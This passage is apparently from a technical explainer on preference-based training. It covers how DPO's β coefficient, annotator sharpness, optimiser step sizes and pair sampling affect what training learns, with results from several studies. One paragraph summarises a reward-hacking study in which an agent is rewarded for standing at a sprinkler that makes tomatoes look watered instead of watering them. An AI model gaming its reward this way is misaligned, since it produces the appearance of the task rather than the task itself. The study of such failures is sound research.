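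The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, creating narrow spikes of probability that barely affect the divergence. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, and the paper also gives a condition that rules it out. The log-probability of each choice must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less preferred as a reward parameter rises cannot later become more preferred. Under this condition,

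expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour)

Improving the human model then steadily lowers the limit on the reward error. In the paper's gridworlds and a Lunar Lander game, small errors in the human model did not cause large reward errors when the condition was likely to hold.

The theorem concerns demonstrations, but calculating c for a single reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model shows that comparisons are vulnerable when votes are nearly unanimous. The curvature c is b²p(1 − p), where p is the vote share. At b = 1, it is 0.25 for an even vote and about 0.01 for a 99% vote, so the multiplier 2/c is 8 if votes stay near even and about 200 if they reach 99%. Predictions from near-unanimous preferences were fragile for the same reason.

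This theorem counts a wrong sharpness as an error, although it is harmless to a developer who only ranks responses. Other errors can change the ranking. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several human biases to see whether a fitted b could compensate for them. Fitting b helped with people who were short-sighted and those who fixated on the most intense moments of a route. When a simulated person had both biases, regret fell from 0.37 with the default b to 0.11 with the fitted b, compared with 0.05 for a system given a correct model of the biases. Fitting b did not help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. For them, the best-fitting b varied across rewards, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not transfer well.

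Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later varied the noise in comparisons directly in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method uses comparisons to correct a flawed, human-written reward function. In their test, an agent should water tomatoes, but the written function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered.

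They simulated annotators with the Bradley-Terry model and divided every difference in reward by a temperature, so a temperature of 2 halves b. At that temperature, the simulated annotators labelled a pair correctly only 75% of the time if they had previously done so 90% of the time, and the repaired reward produced worse behaviour. Raising the temperature by 10%, which lowers 90% to about 88%, had no visible effect.

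The method assumes b = 1 throughout, so it overestimates sharpness when labels are noisier. The reward also can't shrink freely, because the written part has a fixed size and penalties discourage large corrections, at least early on. In this respect, the setup is closer to the grid experiments than to ordinary DPO. But noisier labels also carry less information, and the experiment did not include a method that was given the new temperature, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the wrong assumption. It also covers only one small gridworld.

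### Sharpness that varies between annotators

A single b averages over annotators who may differ widely. The most detailed alternative is to estimate a separate b for each annotator, which can also help weight annotators by reliability. This assumes that they share the same rewards, since otherwise an annotator with unusual tastes looks careless. It also requires many labels from each annotator. Even if the trainer knew that every reward gap was exactly 1, 20 labels from an annotator with b = 1 would give a 95% interval for b of about 0 to 2. With 100 labels, the interval would be about 0.6 to 1.4.

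Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, estimate only how sharpness is distributed across the population. Their model comes from economics, where "mixed logit" models let people differ in how strongly they respond to the same features of a product. In place of one DPO coefficient, the loss averages over a distribution of them:

loss = −log( average of σ(βΔ) over β drawn from p(β) )

Because β = λb, varying β at a fixed λ is the same as varying b. Training adjusts the distribution and the policy together. One version uses a log-normal distribution, approximates the average with 16 random draws, and adds about 2% to training time. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula, and adds about 10%.

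The averaging mainly affects labels that contradict what the policy has learned. Suppose the margin on a pair is −50, so the policy strongly favours the response the annotator rejected. With β fixed at 0.1, the loss is 5.0. If half of annotators have β = 0.02 and half have 0.18, the average is still 0.1, but the loss is only 2.0 and the label's gradient is about a seventh as large. The model treats the label as probably coming from a noisy annotator. This is useful if the label is a mistake, but it would also discount labels from a minority with firm and opposite views. The paper acknowledges that it models differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not differences in what they value.

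Imai and colleagues tested the method on two small open models. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' responses with those of a model that had only supervised training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained models won.

| Data and model | DPO, β = 0.1 | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
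| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The largest gains are on PRISM and Community Alignment, which were designed to cover diverse values. Only five differences from DPO are statistically significant: both gains on PRISM with Pythia, and the gamma version's gain on Community Alignment with Pythia and its two large losses on Anthropic's data. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, but most of its gains could be due to chance.

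It is also unclear whether variation in sharpness caused the gains. MixDPO can change the average β during training, while the DPO runs kept β fixed at 0.1, so some of the improvement may come from a better average. The paper also reports larger margins for every demographic group in PRISM, but a lower β would tend to produce larger margins too.

Interpreting the learned distribution as a measurement of annotators is even harder. The loss contains β only in the product βΔ, so the average β is not an estimate of sharpness. The paper takes the lower variance of β on Anthropic's data as a sign that preferences there are more uniform, but the average β was also lower, which alone would reduce the variance. And if each prompt has only one pair, a flexible enough policy can match any vote share under any distribution of β with a different margin.

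### A learned confidence term

The reward model of Hong, Tang and Wang takes a few example comparisons along with the prompt and infers from them what the current user prefers. For each response, it produces a utility u and a confidence score s. The utilities give a predicted vote share μ = σ(u_w − u_l), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The confidence scores add up to a concentration τ, which describes how certain the model is about that prediction and is easy to mistake for sharpness. Together, μ and τ define a beta distribution over possible vote shares between 0 and 1.

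A prediction of 60% has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points with τ = 10 and about 1.5 points with τ = 1,000. Changing τ leaves the predicted split at 60–40, whereas less noisy annotators would change the split itself.

τ can't measure annotator noise because the training loss favours the same concentration however much annotators disagree. The loss rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises divergence from a uniform distribution over vote shares, with a penalty weight w. The paper proves that the best concentration for a single label is 2 + 1/w. If a share p of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, the same calculation gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + p/w and 1 + (1 − p)/w, which also sum to 2 + 1/w. At w = 0.1, the ideal concentration is 12 for both a unanimous pair and an evenly split one. The developers' choice of w therefore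 determines the confidence, and they lower w as the number of examples grows.

The penalty is still useful. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the model chose the better response 70.8% of the time with 64 example comparisons, up from 60.5% with one. In another test, the researchers reversed some of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choices on new pairs at the same rate. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 with the confidence term but no penalty, and 0.10 with the penalty that weakens as examples accumulate.

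Confidence does affect the scale of rewards when the researchers use this model for reinforcement learning, because they multiply each response's utility by its confidence score after a transformation that keeps the score positive. They describe this step as heuristic. Doubling the transformed score doubles the reward, which for that response is like halving the KL coefficient. A small model trained this way with a penalty weight of w = 0.1 solved 53.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% when rewarded by a direct check of its answers. With w = 0.5 it solved 50.2%, so the advantage depended on w.

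## Setting the DPO coefficient in a real training run

Real runs stop after a few passes through the data, usually before the policy reaches the optimum that the odds rule describes, so the result also depends on how fast the policy moves. In DPO, a smaller β puts the optimum further from the reference policy but also shortens the steps toward it, so a low enough β leaves the trained policy almost where it started.

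### How β sets the step size

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ is

−β σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability, under the current policy, that the annotator would have picked the other response. It starts at one half, when the policy equals the reference and Δ is zero, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The β in front multiplies this factor. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, moves the weights in proportion to the resulting slope times a learning rate, so halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov checked this on a model with 4 billion parameters and found that the size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

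To work out where a run ends up, Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the slope falls below some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands in for noise in the gradients, the gradual lowering of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for Δ gives the stopping margin:

Δ_stop = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

The slope has size β/2 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. If β is below 2τ, the slope is therefore under the tolerance from the first step, and the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β rises above 2τ, the stopping margin climbs to a peak and then declines. With v = β/τ − 1, the stopping margin is log(v) / [τ(v + 1)], which is largest where log v = 1 + 1/v. This gives v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ.

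The formula applies when nothing else in the data contradicts a pair's label, which is true of most preference data. When labels on a pair conflict, the slope reaches zero at the finite margin given by the odds rule.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of human preferences. Each run used SGD for six passes through 36,299 pairs, and only β changed between runs. The peak implied a tolerance of about 0.0006. The table compares the formula's results for that tolerance with the average margin and KL divergence on validation data.

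| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured average margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | not run | not run |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The policy moved furthest from the reference at β = 0.0025, where the KL divergence was 1.00 per token. This is a large change, since the tokens the policy writes are on average about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the reference. Lowering β to 0.0005 cut the divergence by a factor of 24, although a smaller β might be expected to let the policy move further from the reference.

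The formula predicts the shape of the margin curve but not its height. Measured margins are roughly a third of the predictions over most of the range, and Kruzhilov fits the height separately. The tolerance comes from the peak in this same sweep, so the agreement on the peak's location is not an independent test. The run at β = 0.001 also reached about a third of the highest KL, even though it falls in the dead zone. A β of 0.0025 may not suit other runs, because in Kruzhilov's model a higher learning rate lowers the tolerance, which moves the peak to a smaller β.

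### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31, though the first policy has moved twice as far. Comparing validation losses, a common way to choose between training runs, therefore fails when the runs use different values of β.

Kruzhilov showed this with two settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by AI models. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other doubled β and halved the learning rate. The scores below are averages over four random seeds. The win rate is the length-corrected share of AlpacaEval 2 prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's.

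| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Final KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The policy that moved three times as far did 14 points worse. It also followed slightly fewer of the checkable instructions in IFEval, a test that needs no judge model. Kruzhilov gives no score for the starting model in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the better run improved on that model or only degraded it less.

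The losses nearly coincide because both settings have the same product of β and learning rate. The margins grow at the same pace at first, so the run with the larger β gets ahead in βΔ, but it slows down sooner and the other catches up. Two runs on HelpSteer3 had nearly equal losses, but their KL differed tenfold. On Anthropic's dialogue data, two runs with the same product had validation losses that differed by up to 0.03.

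### The normalised loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide by β:

loss = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2]

Neither change affects which policy minimises the loss. The slope becomes −σ(−βΔ), so every run starts with a slope of size one half, whatever its β. If training again stops when the size of the slope falls to τ, the margin is (1/β) log[(1 − τ)/τ], which always grows as β shrinks, with no dead zone or peak. The loss values also become easier to read. For a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback pair, the final training losses under the normalised loss were −17.5 and −9.0.

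The new loss helps with tuning because changing β no longer changes the learning rate as well. In the UltraFeedback pair, for example, both settings correspond to a normalised learning rate of 0.00001, so the 14-point gap comes from β alone. The new loss does not make better models, since under SGD it takes the same steps as ordinary DPO if the engineer multiplies the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov compared the two on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates and eight seeds, and found win rates of 54.7% and 55.5%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

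As β approaches zero, the normalised loss becomes −Δ/2, which is linear in the margin Δ. Training then keeps pushing every margin up at a constant rate, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves. Kruzhilov found this version less stable than any with a positive β.

With some other losses, unlike DPO, a smaller coefficient gives larger first steps. The IPO loss, for example, has a slope of −1/λ at the start. An engineer who switches from DPO to IPO and keeps the old learning rate could see training become unstable at the same small coefficients where DPO barely changed the model.

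### What AdamW hides

Most language-model training uses AdamW, an algorithm that divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If β multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both quantities and cancels. The cancellation is incomplete because AdamW adds a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the factor β taken out of the gradients, the size of a step is

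learning rate × average gradient / (typical size + ε/β)

The last term is negligible at ordinary values of β, but at very small values it dominates, and steps shrink in proportion to β again, as they do under SGD.

Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which AdamW's steps begin to shrink. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the first steps lose half their size at β ≈ 0.00000065 and a tenth at about 0.000006. For Mamba-2, which has a different architecture, the threshold for losing half was about 0.00001 on Anthropic's data. Both thresholds fell by a factor of more than ten as gradients grew during training. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, raises the threshold, and so does a larger ε.

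An engineer using AdamW with β between 0.01 and 0.2 is therefore far from the dead zone, and a smaller β should generally move the policy further. The HelpSteer3 sweep shows the mechanism clearly because it used SGD, but an ordinary AdamW run should not show the same peak. The losses are still misleading under AdamW, because the problem comes from the loss formula, which is the same for every optimiser.

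### Two sweeps with opposite results

Two studies of mathematical reasoning found very different best values of β. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions written by a stronger model. After supervised training on correct solutions, they ran DPO on 53,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

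| β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | collapsed later |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | stable |

During the collapse, the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both fell sharply, and accuracy fell with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger β makes training more stable but limits the accuracy it can reach.

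These three runs are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers chose the learning rates to give similar initial step sizes, keeping the product of β and learning rate the same in all three. That would match the step sizes under SGD, but they used AdamW. If AdamW cancelled β's effect on step size, as Kruzhilov's estimates suggest it would at these values, the run at β = 0.1 took steps about a hundred times smaller than the run at β = 0.001. Its lower learning rate could then explain both its stability and its lower peak.

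Their second comparison is better because they tried several learning rates at each of two values of β. Both values did best at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy at the best checkpoint was 82.3% with β = 0.001 and 81.2% with β = 0.01, so the smaller β still did better, but only by about one percentage point.

They also trained without β, using a loss close to the straight-line limit of Kruzhilov's loss. The resulting model averaged 47.7% over five benchmarks, against 47.2% for the best DPO run and 41.9% for the starting model. Training collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but when they reduced the weight on rejected solutions from 1 to 0.8, it stayed stable at that rate and the average rose to 48.3%. Reducing this weight can therefore also prevent a collapse, and in these experiments it worked slightly better than using β.

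In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) studied whether a model can still learn from questions it always answers correctly, and found that a large β worked best. The model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, solved each arithmetic problem eight times and ranked its solutions by comparing them in pairs. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked solutions formed a preference pair. The test used harder problems of the same kind. All the DPO runs below used the same learning rate and four passes through the data. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is correct.

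| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.8% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.6% | 53.0% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 14.6% | 51.0% |

With β at the usual default of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. Raising β to 5 produced a small gain instead, though still less than ordinary supervised training achieved on one attempt. This was the largest β tested, so an even larger one might have done better. The learning rate was the lowest in the search, so a lower one might have improved the runs with small β.

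Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for a large β to noisy labels. The model's rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much stronger judge. This explanation is consistent with β = λb, which gives noisier annotators a smaller β only if the KL coefficient λ is fixed and there are enough labels to show how the votes split. Here each pair had one label, so training treated every choice as certain, including those that were close to arbitrary. When labels carry so little information, the engineer has good reason to raise λ, which can outweigh the fall in b.

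The difference between the studies is consistent with their difference in label quality. Xu and colleagues checked solutions automatically for correctness, so following their labels further was more likely to help. Choosing the coefficient well also doesn't make up for poor labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hiss and colleagues used DPO to raise accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3% with the model's own judgements, and to 75.5% with judgements from the stronger model.

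### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Before comparing values of β across studies, an engineer needs to know whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. Standard DPO sums them, while other losses divide each response's total by its number of tokens. In length-normalised DPO, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

β_avg · ( log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] / |y_w| − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] / |y_l| )

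where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. If both responses have L tokens, this equals standard DPO with β = β_avg/L. A coefficient of 5 in the averaged loss then matches 0.1 in the summed loss for 50-token responses, 0.01 for 500-token responses and 0.001 for 5,000-token responses. A value that looks like a very heavy penalty can be a light one.

No single conversion between summed and averaged margins works when responses differ in length. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The averaged margin doesn't change, but the summed margin rises by 3, so the loss computed from the summed margin falls as if the policy had learned the preference.

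Averaging also changes what the coefficient controls. When both responses in a pair have the same length, the optimum of the averaged loss fixes the change per token, so the change in the odds between whole responses grows with length. With β_avg = 5 and a 60–40 vote, the odds change by a factor of 5 if the responses have 20 tokens and by a factor of 11 million if they have 200.

Kruzhilov's sweeps and the DPO runs of Xu and colleagues both use summed log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues also tested SimPO, which averages log-probabilities, uses no reference policy and sets a minimum margin between the two responses. DPO with β = 0.001 and SimPO with β = 2 both averaged 47.2% on their benchmarks. The coefficients differ by a factor of 2,000, as the conversion predicts for 2,000-token solutions. The comparison is only rough because the methods also differ in other ways.

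Hiss and colleagues note that their need for a large β agrees with Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. However, Tülu 3 averages log-probabilities over tokens, so for 500-token responses its β of 5 corresponds to 0.01 in the summed loss, a tenth of the usual default. Hiss and colleagues list their loss only as "sigmoid" and don't state whether it sums or averages. If theirs sums, their β of 5 constrains the policy hundreds of times more tightly than Tülu 3's does, and the two results don't support each other.

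### Coefficients that differ between pairs

Some methods vary the coefficient during training. β-DPO (Wu et al., 2024) adjusts β according to data quality and example difficulty. Furuta and colleagues (2024) use soft labels, which record an estimated probability p that the preferred response is really better, and multiply β by 2p − 1. A pair keeps the full coefficient when p is 100%, gets half when p is 75%, and drops out of training when p is 50%. A later method, α-DPO, keeps β fixed and instead raises the required margin on pairs that the policy already separates more than average.

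Kruzhilov's analysis complicates the first two. Lowering β for one pair reduces its share of each training step but raises the margin at which the loss levels off. Under the stopping formula with a tolerance of 0.0006, halving a pair's β from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers its stopping margin from 424 to zero, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the margin from 51 to 88. A method meant to limit training on uncertain pairs can thus let their margins grow larger if training runs long enough.

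AdamW does not remove this problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, which can cancel a factor that all pairs share but not differences between them. Dividing each pair's loss by its own coefficient, as in the normalised loss, would give all pairs the same initial weight, so the coefficient would control only where each pair's loss levels off. Whether that is desirable depends on the aim, since giving doubtful labels less weight may be the useful part of the method.

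As with MixDPO, an adaptive method may beat DPO at one fixed β only because that value was a poor choice. A convincing test would compare the adaptive method with DPO after tuning both β and the learning rate.

### Running a sweep

An estimate of annotator sharpness gives a sensible starting value, λ · b_assumed, but the best setting also depends on the learning rate, training length and label quality. The following procedure takes these into account.

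1. Choose a range of β that suits the loss. For summed log-probabilities, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 cover both sides of the usual default. For averaged ones, multiply these values by the typical response length. If the best result comes at either end, extend the range.

2. Try at least three learning rates for each β. With AdamW, the same rates can serve for every β. With SGD, use the normalised loss, or raise the learning rate in proportion as β falls.

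3. Measure KL divergence at several checkpoints by sampling responses to held-out prompts. Kruzhilov used 256 prompts with eight responses each. Such estimates are noisy when the policy is close to the reference, and one of Kruzhilov's came out slightly negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. Record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately too, because a sharp fall in both is a sign of collapse.

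4. Don't use the DPO loss to choose between values of β. Kruzhilov instead calculates a validation loss with β set to 1 for every run, without the reference policy. This makes runs comparable, but it mainly shows how far each policy has moved toward the preferred responses. In the UltraFeedback pair, it would tend to favour the run with the lower win rate.

5. Plot performance on held-out tasks against KL for every checkpoint. If two settings fall on the same curve, they are different ways of moving the policy the same distance, and the choice between them matters little. If one performs better at the same KL, prefer it. If performance falls as KL rises, the policy may be exploiting errors in the labels, and an earlier checkpoint or a larger β is safer.

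6. Repeat the best settings with several random seeds, then test the winner on prompts that played no part in the selection. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the standard deviation of win rates across seeds was between one and three points, so a lead of a point or two from a single run could easily be chance.

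## How scale and pair sampling change the winner when annotators disagree

If all annotators share one reward, a wrong scale changes how far training moves the policy but not how it ranks responses by reward. When annotators want different things, both the sharpness of their choices and the mix of responses they compare can change which response training favours most.

### Why one reward cannot fit a divided group

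Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups of annotators.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1. Members of group A pick the first response over the second 99.3% of the time, while members of group B do so 0.2% of the time. Across both groups, the first response beats the second in 49.8% of comparisons and the third in 57.5%, and the second beats the third in 52.0%.

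No Bradley-Terry model can produce these three figures. In such a model, the log-odds of the first response beating the third equal the log-odds of the first beating the second plus those of the second beating the third. Here those two values are −0.0084 and 0.0815. Their sum, 0.0731, implies that the first response beats the third 51.8% of the time, but the actual rate is 57.5%.

The mismatch arises because the sigmoid flattens when the gap between responses is large. The second response is better by 0.5 on average, and an annotator with that gap would choose it 62% of the time. But group B prefers the second response by 6, while the other group prefers the first by 5. Annotators in both groups almost always choose the response they prefer, so group B's stronger preference has little effect on the votes, and the second response wins only 50.2% of the time.

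### What the fitted reward ranks instead

The Borda count, a response's average chance of beating another one drawn from μ, takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that reward fitting ranks responses by this count. With unlimited data, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward of a response y is

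μ(y) · Σ_z μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)]

where the sum runs over all responses z. The slope is zero at the optimum, so

Borda(y) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher fitted reward. The same proof covers DPO if β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] replaces r(y), so DPO raises the probability of the response with the highest Borda count by the largest factor.

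The proof assumes that every response can have its own score, which may not be true for a policy with limited flexibility. When annotators have different preferences, ranking responses by Borda count can give a different order than ranking them by average reward.

### How annotator noise changes the winner

Suppose μ gives the three responses equal probability, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. At b = 1, the first response's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.498 + 0.575)/3 = 0.524. Shirali and colleagues also consider annotators with a noise temperature of 2, which halves b. The resulting Borda counts are below.

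| Noise temperature | Sharpness b | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.522 | 0.464 |

The first response wins at temperature 1 and the second wins at temperature 2, although nobody's rewards have changed. The winner changes at a sharpness of about 0.63.

The noisier annotators produce the better ranking here because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero. When b is small, a gap twice as large moves the vote about twice as far, so votes reflect how much people care. As b approaches zero, the Borda order approaches the order of average reward. At high sharpness, both large and moderate gaps produce near-certain votes. (Noisy annotators are still no bargain, since developers need more of their votes to find the winner.)

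Disagreement also shrinks the fitted rewards. At temperature 1, the first response's fitted reward is only 0.067 higher than the second's, so DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2. Maximising average reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would instead multiply the odds of the second over the first by 148. Lowering β would only increase the first response's lead, so tuning β can't correct the order.

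Shirali and colleagues give another example, with summaries of different lengths. One third of users give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third have the opposite tastes, with 4 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long. The rest give 1 to medium and 0 to the others. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium. But at b = 1, medium beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and has the highest Borda count. Its win rate rises to 58.8% at b = 2 and falls to 47.6% at b = 0.5, where it comes last. Medium therefore does better when annotators choose the summary they prefer more consistently, even though no group gives it a reward above 1.

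These examples treat average reward as the right target, which requires a common unit for different people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues assume that both groups are equally sharp. But votes depend only on the product of sharpness and reward, so group B could have rewards of 1.5, 4.5 and 2 with twice the sharpness. Its members would vote the same way, but the average rewards would become 3.75, 2.75 and 3, making the first response the best and the second the worst. Whether DPO chose the wrong winner therefore depends on the assumption of equal sharpness, which can't be tested using the votes.

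### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The sampling distribution μ can reverse the result even if the annotators stay the same. Shirali and colleagues report that when b = 1 and μ gives the first two responses equal probability, raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 0.02 to 0.04 moves DPO's preference from the second response to the first. The switch happens at about 0.037.

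The first response is preferred to the third 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the second, but it narrowly loses to the second head to head. The second response therefore wins when the third is rare, and the first wins when the third is more common. The second leads by about 0.001 when the third response's share is 0.02, and the first leads by only about 0.00015 when that share is 0.04. With equal shares, the first response's lead grows to 0.017.

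A developer can change these shares without meaning to. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and doubling the paraphrases of the third response would roughly double its share. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of paraphrases in a dataset may depend on how it was sampled and filtered. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

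Leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' pairwise votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its ranking can therefore depend on which models it pairs most often, and that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether real opinions produce such reversals. In one survey, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning, and estimated each group's rewards from its answers.

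With uniform sampling, option C had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. Option D had the highest average reward. Moving 20 percentage points of probability between options in the sampling distribution changed the Borda winner.

Most questions were more stable. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking for 306 (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). For half of the questions whose ranking could change, shifting less than 23 percentage points of sampling probability was enough. These figures depend on the model that converts survey answers into rewards, since nobody in the surveys compared pairs of options. Sorting respondents into three political groups also hides much of the disagreement within each group. Still, the surveys show that sampling can matter even when opinions are less neatly opposed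 than in the three-response example.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

More data makes the Borda counts more precise, but the fit still ranks by them. Estimating average reward would require information that anonymous comparisons don't contain.

Suppose 20% of annotators prefer one response by a gap of 6 and the other 80% prefer its rival by 0.51. At b = 1, the votes split evenly, yet the first response has an average reward 0.79 higher. The votes would also split evenly if the two responses were swapped, making the other one better, or if everyone were indifferent. No number of single anonymous votes can distinguish these three populations. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal the ranking by average reward.

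Taking a majority vote on each pair before training doesn't solve this either. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do so. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the three-response example, the second response wins at both noise levels. But at b = 1 its majority over the first is 50.2%, and confirming a lead that small would take roughly 200,000 labels on that one pair.

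Knowing which labels came from the same person, or the same kind of person, helps. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, which allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every group labels every pair, they can recover the best policy exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. The odds of a unanimous vote for one response over the other are the product of each group's odds, so the log-odds are b times the sum of the groups' reward gaps. Dividing this sum by the number of groups gives the average gap.

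This method wastes most of the data when groups disagree strongly. For the first two responses in the example, the groups agree only 0.9% of the time at b = 1, although 73% of those unanimous votes correctly favour the second response. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the best policy must ignore pairs on which the groups disagree. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores uses all the labels, but it takes more compute.

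The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's ranking agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the experiment avoided the method's main drawback because they sampled simulated votes on each pair until all three groups agreed.

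### How much average utility a method can lose

When the winner changes, users may lose a little utility or a lot. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy within the KL limit could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations, reference policies and KL limits. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

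Users' utilities lie between 0 and 1, each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness b, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. The main difficulty is again the sigmoid's curve, which prevents vote shares from revealing average utilities. Gölz and colleagues deal with it by placing the curve between two straight-line expressions. If U(x) is the average utility of response x, then

b[ℓU(x) − U(y)/4] ≤ P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ b[U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)], with ℓ = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b

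Here 1/4 is the sigmoid's maximum slope, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and b. The bounds hold for each user's utilities. Because the bounds are linear, they also hold for the averages.

The ratio of the two slopes, 1/(4ℓ), measures how far the sigmoid departs from a straight line. It equals

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

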